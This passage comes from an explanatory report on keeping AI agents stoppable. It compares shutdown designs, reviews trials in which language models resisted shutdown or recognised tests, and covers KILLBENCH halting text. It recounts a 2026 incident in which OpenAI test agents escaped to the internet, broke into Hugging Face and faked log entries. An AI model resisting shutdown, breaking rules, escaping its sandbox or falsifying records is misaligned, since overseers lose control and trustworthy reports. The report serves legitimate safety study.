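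Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on uncertainty. They imagine a system that tries to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction and is unsure only about what produces it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and they would expect it to resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. If people told it they were unhappy, it would only gain more data about how to satisfy them. The system is uncertain only within the rules its designers wrote, so its uncertainty does not help if those rules are wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the robot's goal is to serve the person's real interests.

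For systems of limited capability, a more ordinary danger is that the agent misjudges *p*. Suppose the robot in the example puts *p* at 97% when it is really 80%. It goes ahead, which gives the person an expected value of 4, when waiting would have given 6.8. Designers can avoid relying on the agent's confidence by having the surrounding program make it wait. If a bookkeeper has to release every payment, the manufacturer's agent will wait for her even when it is certain that the invoice is genuine. This takes up more of her time with every decision that the program refers to her.

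### Indifference to how long a run lasts

Thornley's theorem shows that an agent with a preference about its shutdown button will try to influence the button, so one approach is to remove the preference. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is one complete run from start to shutdown. A POST-agent prefers a five-minute run with three finished jobs to a five-minute run with two, but has no preference between a five-minute run and an hour-long one, whatever it achieves in each. It therefore has no reason to give anything up to run for longer.

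Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, try to train this behaviour. The reward they use becomes smaller if the agent keeps choosing runs of the same length, so the agent does best by mixing lengths at random while doing good work in each. They measure the result with two scores, which Thorstad sets out in full. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

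Neutrality = −Σ P(*l*) × log₂ P(*l*)

Here P(*l*) is the probability that the agent's run has length *l*, and Σ means the sum over all lengths. With two possible lengths, an agent scores 1 if it chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

Usefulness compares what the agent achieves in a run with the best that any agent could achieve in a run of that length:

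Usefulness = Σ P(*l*) × (coins expected in a run of length *l*) / (most coins possible in a run of length *l*)

Gridworlds are simple simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent collects coins by moving onto them, and can delay the end of the game by moving onto a button. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues reported that simple agents could learn to be both neutral and useful on such boards. Cullen and colleagues extended this to neural-network agents and tested them on boards they had not seen in training. They report that the agents scored close to the maximum for both neutrality and usefulness, and that their usefulness was 11% higher than that of ordinarily trained agents with one training algorithm and 18% higher with another.

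These percentages are easy to misread, because Usefulness is not the number of coins collected. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run and 10 in a long one. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5

The neutral agent takes every coin available in whichever run it chooses, so its Usefulness is a perfect 1. But an ordinary agent would always choose the long run and collect 10 coins, and the neutral agent collects 45% fewer on average. If the long run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5, nearly half fewer. If there were ten possible run lengths and only the longest offered many coins, it would collect about 90% fewer.

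Thorstad compares this agent to a person who decides not to pay his taxes because he will be better off for it whether or not he ends up in jail. That person ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the neutral agent ignores its own influence over how long it runs. Thorstad considers the lost coins a high "safety tax" (performance given up for safety) and doubts that it is worth accepting until someone has shown that agents would otherwise resist shutdown in cases that matter. Cullen and colleagues accept that their Usefulness score does not measure usefulness in the everyday sense.

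This drawback arises only where the agent can choose how long to run. An operator who starts an agent for each job and decides when it ends would lose much less, because neutrality doesn't stop an agent from working well within the time it has. The problem is harder for a robot that has to recharge itself, because if it gives no weight to running for longer, it may have no reason to interrupt its work to plug itself in.

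Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned, or further trained, two existing language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each has about eight billion weights, so they are small by 2026 standards and reasonable examples of systems of limited capability. After fine-tuning, the models chose between run lengths at random and did well within each, including on prompts unlike those in training. The researchers then tested them in a different kind of situation, where a model could give something up to influence when it would be shut down.

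| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The lower row looks like a nearly complete success, but the upper row is less encouraging. A language model usually picks its output at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so a model with a 0.30 probability of paying would pay in about three cases out of ten. Cullen and colleagues call their results early evidence. The models also read about their choice over shutdown in a prompt, which is very different from discovering in the middle of a job that they could interfere with their stop mechanism.

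Even a perfect POST-agent would not meet all four requirements. It would have no more reason to repair a broken shutdown button than to break a working one, and it might create another agent that does resist shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* replies that people would probably notice such an agent in time, because a POST-agent would not give up anything to hide it. This is plausible if someone is monitoring what the POST-agent does.

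### Making shutdown the goal

The last design, proposed by Goldstein and Robinson (2024) in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, is an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. Its designers put obstacles in the way of shutdown and promise to shut it down once it has done some useful work. If it cannot get past the obstacles, doing the work is its best way of reaching its goal.

If an AI's goal is to be shut down, obstacles to shutdown can also test its abilities. Developers worried about hacking could keep the shutdown button in a digital safe that only a skilled hacker could open. An AI that developed the skill would open the safe and switch itself off, and its owners would then know it had learned to hack. Goldstein and Robinson call this a tripwire.

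They see two other advantages. Shutdown is much easier to define and reward than human flourishing. An AI that has shut down also cannot go on acting, whereas one told to make at least a thousand paperclips can never be completely sure that it has succeeded, so it may go on making and counting them indefinitely.

Conitzer adds a secondary goal, which the AI pursues if it cannot shut itself down. He also proposes two sandboxes, or closed computing environments, one inside the other. The AI works in the inner one, which is deliberately weak enough that any AI with a worrying ability can break out. A simple, reliable off switch is just outside it. The outer sandbox is as strong as its builders can make it, so that the switch is much easier to reach than the rest of the world. To detect unrestricted internet access, for example, the designers could tell the AI about a website that shuts it down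 when it visits.

Soares and colleagues warned that an agent with too much to gain from shutdown might harm people to make them press the button. Goldstein and Robinson accept that this could happen, and give the example of an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals but produces disturbing pictures instead. They propose making misbehaviour a slower route to shutdown than honest work, perhaps by leaving a misbehaving AI on but reducing its computing power until it could do almost nothing. They think giving an AI the goal of being shut down lets designers fail safely and try again.

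This seems less reassuring for an agent with real responsibilities. If the manufacturer's agent sought shutdown and had to prepare 50 invoices to earn it, it could probably get itself stopped within minutes by making a single absurd payment. The bookkeeper would be right to stop it quickly, but doing so would reward the mistake. Delaying the stop would remove the reward but leave a misbehaving agent running.

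The goal can also go wrong in other ways. Training might teach the AI to value pressing the button instead of shutting down, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. Conitzer worries about an AI that shuts itself down by destroying everything around it, or first makes other AIs to ensure that it stays off. He also doubts that people would keep to the plan. If the AI kept switching itself off, its owners might strengthen the inner sandbox each time to get their work done, until it no longer caught anything dangerous. Goldstein and Robinson admit that the AI may not be corrigible, because it may resist attempts to remove the shutdown goal.

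A less capable AI may not even be able to work out which abilities it would need to reach the shutdown button. It would then not set off its tripwires, which is the correct result. But the owner of a limited system already knows that the system cannot hack a safe, and so gains little by giving it a reason to misbehave.

### Comparing the designs

These designs differ more in whether the agent would keep safety measures in repair than in whether it would stop. Utility indifference, safe interruptibility and POST make the agent indifferent to the button, so it neither attacks nor maintains it. The robot in the off-switch game values the switch as a source of information. With *p* at 50% and a person who errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 3.5 and the best alternative is worth 0, so the robot would give up as much as 3.5 to mend a broken switch. With *p* at 90%, it would give up only 0.9.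 A shutdown-seeking agent would also mend the switch, but so that it could be shut down.

| Design | Why the agent accepts a stop | Does it have reason to keep the switch working? | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Compensation makes up for what it loses | No | Designers must write both goals as exact scores | Proofs in a simple model |
| Safe interruptibility | It learns as if interruptions will not recur | No | The stop must sometimes fail during learning | Proofs about particular learning algorithms |
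| Uncertainty about the goal | A stop tells it that its plan was probably bad | Yes, while it is unsure and trusts the person | A person's time for each decision | Proofs, and statistical models of preferences |
| POST | It has no preference between runs of different lengths | No | Lost performance where a longer run would achieve more | Gridworlds and two small language models |
| Shutdown as the goal | A stop is what it is trying to achieve | Yes | It may misbehave in order to be stopped | Arguments and imagined cases |

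Only the work on POST includes a trial on language models, in which training roughly halved the models' tendency to influence their shutdown. The papers behind the other designs rely on mathematics, small simulated problems or thought experiments. Several assume an agent with an explicit score for every outcome, but nobody writes such a score into a language model. Goldstein and Robinson think training an AI to seek shutdown would be considerably easier than training it to weigh its goals as precisely as utility indifference requires.

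Conitzer notes that designers can add a shutdown goal to other safety techniques, but some techniques conflict. A shutdown-seeking agent prefers short runs to long ones, so it cannot satisfy POST, which rules out preferences between runs of different lengths. In the off-switch game, the robot has a reason to accept being stopped because the stop gives it information about what the human wants. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever stop it has no use for that information.

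Most people who run a system of limited capability did not train it and cannot change its goals, but they can still achieve some of what these designs aim for. They can make the agent wait by using a program that holds each payment until a person approves it. They can fix the length of every run, so that the agent has less to gain from prolonging it. They can also connect every helper to the stop mechanism, so that they do not need the agent to care whether the mechanism works. None of these measures depends on what the model has learned, which matters because Qwen was still willing to pay to influence its shutdown about 30% of the time after training designed to prevent this.

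## Testing whether a model obeys an instruction to stop

An operator who cannot change a model's goals can still test whether it stops when told to, by giving it some work, telling it to stop partway through, and counting how often it carries on. The results depend so heavily on the details of the test that the same model can look almost perfectly obedient in one version and mostly disobedient in another.

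### What the 2025 trials showed

In the best-known trials, which Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models. The three most capable resisted between 88% and 95% of the time when a shutdown would interrupt their work. They had been warned of the shutdown but not instructed to allow it. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it.

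He has four reservations about treating the trials as evidence of a catastrophic danger. Nothing harmful would have happened if the models had carried on. Schlatter and colleagues studied only one task. Most of the failures to stop came from one model, xAI's Grok 4, and clearer instructions can eliminate them.

Operators also need models to obey routine instructions to stop, so it matters less to them that the task was harmless. A harmless task may even have encouraged resistance, since a model solving mathematics problems has no reason to think that continuing is dangerous.

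The reservation that the trials used only one task is stronger. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials, but repeating one task only gives a more exact answer about that task. A later test supports the paper's findings. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model released in October 2026. The model prevented its shutdown in 39% of tests when it was only warned of the shutdown and in 2% when it was told to allow it. This test added little variety because it also used a series of mathematics problems, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*.

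Thorstad is right about Grok 4 only when the models were told to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 resisted about as often as Grok 4. When the user's message told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the message explained that they should comply even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

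### How much the wording should matter

Thorstad's last reservation is based on work by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind. They told three models that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, and explained how to allow it. Resistance disappeared across 1,000 trials with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 500 each with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

Anything other than immediate compliance counted as a failure, which is stricter than counting only successful resistance. By that measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of trials after a bare warning, 84% after a simple instruction and 100% after a clearer one. In a control condition where the order to shut down came only after the work was finished, all three models always complied. This suggests that the models had been trying to finish the task and had no strong tendency to avoid shutdown itself.

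Thorstad also reports full compliance when the models were told that a more capable system would replace them. He concludes that both the request and the reason for it should be clear. But these models also received the clearer instruction, which had already produced full compliance without a reason. The trial shows that giving an unwelcome reason did not reduce compliance, but it could not show whether a good reason increases it. To find out, a tester would have to add a reason to an instruction that models sometimes disobey.

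The opposing view is that a stop mechanism should not depend on careful wording. A bookkeeper who notices a forged invoice may type only "stop", and nobody can write a precise instruction in advance for every emergency. A sentence that prevents one kind of interference may also not prevent another, such as hiding a fault so that no one thinks of stopping the agent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not claim that their wording would work everywhere. They regard ambiguous instructions as a source of accidents, which is a different problem from a model pursuing its own ends but still leaves the operator with an agent running when it should not be.

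*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports the surprising result that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. Many operators would naturally put a rule about shutdown in the system prompt.

Clear wording takes almost no effort and makes a large difference, but these results are a poor reason to rely on it. If adding one sentence can cut a model's failure rate from 39% to 2%, omitting it can raise the rate again. A tester should therefore try both a hurried request and the best available instruction. The difference between the two results shows how much the operator's safety depends on someone choosing the right words.

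### Designing a test for the invoice agent

The manufacturer could test its invoice-paying agent on a practice copy of its accounts, with an imitation of the bank. The agent would get the same batch of invoices under several conditions:

| Condition | What the manufacturer learns |
|---|---|
| Nobody asks the agent to stop | How often it finishes, and how often it breaks down by itself |
| It gets only a warning that a stop is coming | What it does when nobody has told it to allow the stop |
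| It gets a hurried request to stop | Whether it obeys ordinary language |
| It gets a clear instruction to stop, without a reason | How much clarity adds |
| It gets the same instruction with a reason | How much the reason adds |
| It gets the same instruction after finishing its work | Whether unfinished work is what leads it to carry on |

The run without a request is especially important for a weak model, because a model that often breaks down can look obedient. Suppose the agent finishes 70% of its batches when nobody interrupts it and 7% when someone tells it to stop. It seems to have stopped in 93% of cases, but 30% of the batches would have failed anyway. Of the batches it would have finished, it carried on with about

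7 / 70 = 10%

The tasks should vary in length and in how much work remains when the request to stop arrives. Fangcun found that DeepSeek's model sometimes broke explicit rules in long tasks. In one, it halted another agent's program to free memory, despite an instruction to leave that program alone. Processing a short batch of invoices might never create that kind of pressure.

The manufacturer also has to decide what counts as stopping. A sensible rule would be that the agent sends nothing more to the bank and starts no new helper after the request to stop. The imitation bank should keep the record. Rzeczpospolita reports that the DeepSeek model sometimes left no trace of a forbidden change by the end of a task, so the manufacturer has to watch the whole run, not just the result.

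### How many trials are enough

Suppose the agent stops correctly in all 300 trials. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If it failed 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. A higher failure rate would make a clean result even less likely. The manufacturer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no more than about 1%. For *n* trials without a failure, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*. By this rule, the clean results of Rajamanoharan and Nanda allow a failure rate of up to 0.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.6% for each of the OpenAI models.

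The uncertainty in a low failure rate also depends on the number of trials. Rzeczpospolita reports that the DeepSeek model failed 2.56% of the time under a clear instruction. That could mean one failure in 39 trials or ten in 390. The true rate could be as high as 12% in the first case, but only a little over 4% in the second.

Even a very low rate becomes important when many agents are running. About 1,200 agents took part in the test that led to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of ignoring an instruction to stop, the chance of at least one doing so would be

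1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

| Trials without a failure | Highest likely failure rate | Failures to expect among 1,200 agents at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 114 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 12 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.12 |

A tester would need about 70,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the chance of all 1,200 agents stopping is at least 95%. Running that many trials is possible for a short automated task, but few operators could afford it for work that takes an agent hours.

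Copies of one model are unlikely to behave independently, since they share the same weights and may all receive the same message. In the extreme case, all 1,200 would fail together one time in 1,000 and none would fail otherwise, though the average number of failures would still be 1.2. The trials may not be independent either. If the manufacturer runs one batch of invoices 300 times, the 1% bound applies to that batch and is much weaker evidence about the invoices the agent will process next month.

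### When a model recognises the test

All of this arithmetic assumes that the model behaves in use as it does under test. It may not, if it can tell the two apart. Suppose a model recognises 80% of its trials as tests and fails 1% of those, but fails 10% of the others. The measured failure rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

If the model never mistakes real use for a test, it will fail to stop 10% of the time in real use. Running more trials would only make the misleading 2.8% figure more precise.

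Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model acted to avoid shutdown in 40% of relevant cases, and in 12% with additional guardrails. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment but had no say over its findings. Concordia AI often saw signs that the model recognised the shutdown test, and advises caution in interpreting the result. Fangcun gives a similar warning about DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

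In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its safety tests, Anthropic reports that the model can often distinguish tests from real use even when it does not say so. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signs of this awareness, some kinds of bad behaviour increased modestly. The blogger thezvi, who quotes the card in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agrees with Anthropic that this awareness is not yet distorting the results much, but expects later models to recognise tests more often and mention it less. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) cites audits of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, that found unspoken awareness of testing in shutdown scenarios specifically.

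A model that recognizes a test does not always behave better. When Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply, it often wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown warning might be part of the puzzle it had to solve, so the artificial setting may have caused some of the resistance. A tester who finds signs that a model recognized the test therefore cannot assume that the true failure rate is higher than the measured one.

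Testers can compare trials in which the model's reasoning mentions a test with trials in which it does not, but this misses cases where the model recognizes a test without saying so. Making the test resemble ordinary work helps more. The manufacturer could use real past invoices and the agent's normal instructions, and send the request to stop at an unremarkable moment. It could also occasionally stop the working agent for maintenance and record what happens. Those stops are part of the agent's real use, so the model has no artificial setting to notice.

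An operator needs to know how often a model stops, under which instruction and in how many trials. A developer's overall verdict cannot replace these measurements. For example, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes "no new concerning alignment properties", which is a judgement about the model as a whole.

### Stopping an agent that belongs to someone else

Sometimes the person who needs an agent to stop does not run it and cannot give it instructions. A website owner, for example, may find a stranger's agent collecting personal data from the site. Lee, Kim and Park built a benchmark, KILLBENCH, to test whether text placed on a web page can halt an agent that reads it.

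The benchmark has 550 harmful tasks, including harassment, spreading misinformation and scanning a site for weaknesses, set on seven imitation websites. Another 250 harmless tasks test whether the text also stops legitimate agents. The models tested were Grok-4.3, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, two open-weight models (Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6) and a Qwen model with its safety training removed.

Lee and colleagues exclude runs in which the agent refuses a harmful task before reaching the text when they calculate the halt rate. Suppose an agent refuses 60 of 100 tasks outright, halts on reading the text in 20, and carries on at least partway in the other 20. Its halt rate is 50%, because it halted in 20 of the 40 runs it didn't refuse.

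By this measure, the best of four texts halted agents 47% of the time on average, and the worst about 4%. The best single combination, using Grok-4.3, reached 98%. Every text did worse when the person running the agent had told it in advance to ignore such signals. This is a serious weakness, because someone who uses an agent for harm has good reason to give that instruction.

The results on the harmless tasks were more discouraging. Lee and colleagues ran these tasks only on GPT-5.2, which finished 79% of them without a halting text. The table compares the four halting texts on that model. The shares in its middle column are out of all harmful tasks, including those the agent refused on its own.

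| Halting text | Harmful tasks halted on reading it | Harmless tasks still completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79% |
| A | 53% | 1% |
| B | 50% | 22% |
| C | 32% | 2% |
| D | 6% | 48% |

Text B has the best balance, but it would still block many harmless jobs on a site where most visiting agents are harmless. If 10,000 agents like these visited and 100 of them were there to do harm, Text B would halt about 50 of the harmful ones. It would also stop the other agents from finishing about 5,600 harmless jobs, or 112 for each harmful agent halted. Lee and colleagues suggest putting such text only on pages where an agent could do serious harm, such as those for payments or account settings.

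Their halt rates are also higher than a site owner should expect, because every agent that did not refuse its task at the start was certain to see the text. If only half the agents visiting a real site read the right page, a text that halts 47% of its readers would halt about 24% of the agents. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once, so small differences between texts or models mean little. They measured whether the agent halted, which does not show whether it had already done harm.

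A site owner with no other means of stopping an agent may find even this worthwhile. Someone who runs their own agent can do much better by stopping it through the program that runs it. An agent that obeys a stop instruction in any text it reads is also easy for a stranger to disrupt.

### Comparing weaker and stronger models

In the trials by Schlatter and colleagues, the three most capable models resisted most, which seems to suggest that weaker models are safer. This may be partly because resisting takes some skill, and a weak model may fail at it. But two of those three models obeyed almost perfectly once they had an instruction, so capability alone does not explain their behaviour.

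Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods, and that it was less dangerous than the leading models in every area tested. Without guardrails, it still acted to avoid shutdown in 40% of relevant cases, so limited capability does not ensure that a model will stop when told to.

KILLBENCH, unlike the 2025 trials, found that the smaller open-weight models were harder to stop. Averaged over the texts and ways of running the agents, GPT-5.2 halted 46% of the time, Qwen3.6 26% and Gemma 4 9%. Gemma 4 also completed 99.5% of the harmful tasks when there was no halting text, against 38% for GPT-5.2, so its low halt rate may reflect weaker safety training as much as weaker abilities. The Qwen model without safety training complicates this explanation, because it halted 19% of the time, about twice as often as Gemma 4.

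These results are compatible because the tests required different things of a model. In the 2025 trials, a model had to act to keep running, so one that could not do so would obey by default. In KILLBENCH, a model had to read and understand an unexpected message, then give up its task. A less capable model may do badly at that even if it has no tendency to resist.

An operator therefore can't infer from an agent's capability score whether it will stop. Updating a model can also change whether it obeys. Fangcun found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was better than earlier V4 models at obeying explicit instructions to allow shutdown, though it still often resisted when given only a warning. If the manufacturer replaces the model behind its invoice agent, it needs to rerun the tests, including the hurried request, even if the new model comes from the same developer and has a better safety record.

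## Noticing a fault and stopping in time

Even an agent that obeys every instruction to stop goes on doing harm until somebody gives the instruction. If it does harm at a steady rate *h*, the total is roughly

*h* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃) + *e*

where *t*₁ is the time people take to notice the fault, *t*₂ the time they take to decide on a stop, and *t*₃ the time they take to carry it out. The last term, *e*, is the harm from effects already under way, which a stop may come too late to prevent.

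Suppose an update makes the manufacturer's invoice-paying agent pay some invoices twice, at a cost of £600 an hour. The bookkeeper notices six hours later, when she checks the bank statement. She needs the owner's permission to stop the agent, and it takes her an hour and a half to reach him. Stopping it takes ten minutes, and £400 of duplicate payments already in the bank's queue go out anyway. The company loses

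£600 × (6 + 1.5 + 1/6) + £400 = £5,000

| Improvement | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | £5,000 |
| A switch that works instantly | £4,900 |
| Permission for the bookkeeper to stop the agent herself | £4,100 |
| An alert 15 minutes after the fault begins | £1,550 |
| The alert and the permission together | £650 |

A perfect switch saves only £100, while an early alert saves £3,450. Once the company has the alert, most of the remaining loss comes from waiting for the owner. If it also fixes that delay, most of the loss still left is the £400 in the queue, which it could reduce only by cancelling payments faster.

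The formula underestimates the harm caused by delay when the rate of harm rises, as it does when a program copies itself or gains access to more machines. If the rate doubles every hour, about as much harm occurs in the last hour before the program is stopped as in all the earlier hours combined.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a series of delays

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved all of these delays. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could redact non-public information, and its response to the incident was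 outside the scope of their investigation. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided therefore relies on the company's own statements.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training have reached the internet without permission, and an internal OpenAI team notices at around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop |
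| 4–5 July | The agents' activity makes an internal service unavailable. Staff find a serious compromise, take the service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents begin extracting data from Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
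| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19 July | A new alert concerns OpenAI's own systems. Staff begin stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI discovers that its agents were behind the break-in |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of models mainly responsible, then finds and shuts down one more version |

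Hugging Face took nearly 58 hours to end the intrusion, counting from the first confirmed extraction of its data to the agents' last recorded action. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over the whole campaign, which began on 9 July. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) include 1,135 actions on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July. Cutting the agents off at the end of 10 July would have prevented about 72% of the recorded actions.

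The break-in began on a Saturday. Several of Hugging Face's security tools picked up signs of it, but according to noze nobody connected them, and the system ranked the alerts too low. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted analysis with linking the signals that eventually exposed the intrusion. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

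The attack had already slowed before Hugging Face ended it. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended around the start of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator it had identified, but it does not know why. The fall in activity that followed was partly luck, so the cut-off on 13 July is weaker evidence of successful containment than it seems. Some agents had set up automatic processes that sent information to the others after their own runs had ended.

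Tracing the attack to its source took another week. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came from the agents' activity in its own systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned of the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials. Hugging Face said it had already revoked them because the attackers had used them.

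The delays after that alert gave the agents more time to act. Before staff began stopping the tests, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created an administrator account for themselves. Staff deleted the account about seven hours after they began stopping the tests. Until then, any agent still running could have used it.

### What an earlier stop would have achieved

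OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the agents first took data from Hugging Face, so the company had time to act.

It is less clear that stopping the test on 27 June would have been enough. OpenAI shut down the compromised service on 5 July, fixed the faults it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day the agents got back onto the internet by another route. The leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet understand that the agents had been communicating with one another, or why it mattered. A stop gives people time to find the cause, but OpenAI resumed testing before it understood an important part of the problem. The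 decision to resume may therefore have mattered more than the earlier decision not to stop.

OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. It estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. No outside investigator has confirmed this estimate. Even if it is right, an alert removes only the delay in noticing a fault. People investigated the June alert, identified the test that had caused it and let the test continue.

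### Failures that would affect a weak system too

The break-in depended on high capability. The agents found previously unknown security flaws, worked together by the hundreds and adapted when OpenAI closed one route. A small model running a routine office task could not do the same.

Highly capable agents could also tamper with the evidence. METR found that agents had faked some entries in about 7% of the records it examined, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The accounts are hard to reconcile, but either way, investigators can no longer assume that a strong agent's record is complete. Most weak agents could not alter their logs unless somebody had given them access to the files.

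Other failures had little to do with how capable the agents were, and could happen even with a simple program that sends customers the wrong bills. Staff dismissed an alert because they recognised the test that had caused it. One team saw forbidden activity, but the people in charge of incidents did not understand it until much later. Different tools each recorded part of the problem, and nobody combined the records.

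An unknown owner poses a similar problem. Hugging Face could block the agents but could not end their runs, and the victim of a crude program that overloads a website with requests is in much the same position. Inside OpenAI, many research jobs shared one credential for the service the agents misused, which would make it harder to tell which job took a particular action, however weak the model.

Hugging Face also lost time when its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked their requests because the material contained real attack code, so they had to switch to an open-weight model on their own machines. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready, which would help just as much against an unsophisticated attack.

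SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly attributes the novelty of the case to the attacker's speed and autonomy, and considers the other lessons, such as isolating the machines that execute code, old ones. For a limited system, the delays may be just as long, but the harm per hour is usually lower. That harm still depends on what the system is connected to, as Knight Capital's order router showed.

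### How often anything stops a harmful system

Perez found no stop in about 80% of reported incidents. His study is broader evidence than one famous incident, which cannot show whether slow or missing stops are common. He began with 1,480 harms and near misses from 2003 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database and used 80 of them to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then each coded the rest without access to the other's answers.

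The models classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Where their classifications differed, Perez applied rules he had fixed in advance, but he decided the disputed cases involving agents or physical harm himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

Of these, 972 involved no stop. Withdrawing a system after it had finished doing harm did not count as a stop. The 972 include a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky. The total therefore includes accidents that were over before anyone could have intervened, in which a faster decision would not have helped.

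Institutions carried out most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew 76 systems, government agencies halted 58, courts stopped 41, and platforms or other infrastructure providers cut off 34. A technical cut-off in the system itself, the closest thing to a kill switch, accounted for only the remaining 32.

In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something it needed was missing. What was missing varied with the system's autonomy:

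| Kind of system | Incidents | Share stopped | Where something was missing, share lacking the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that only produce an output | 883 | 18% | 13% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 210 | 23% | 42% |
| Systems that act over many steps with little supervision | 120 | 32% | 86% |

Where technology was not the missing element, Perez judged that nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require a stop. His example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Courts kept using it for years after researchers and defendants had challenged its accuracy and fairness, because no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it. Authority was the missing element in 92% of cases of economic harm but only 20% of cases of physical harm.

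The last row of the table is weak evidence about software agents. Perez's most autonomous group includes self-driving cars and patrol robots, and only six of its 30 cases that lacked the technology involved software agents. He found only two cases of resistance in the whole set: a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer, and a chatbot that resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it.

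The two models' agreement shows how far to trust the coding. They agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but many of those agreements could have come about by chance, because "no stop" was by far the commonest answer. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

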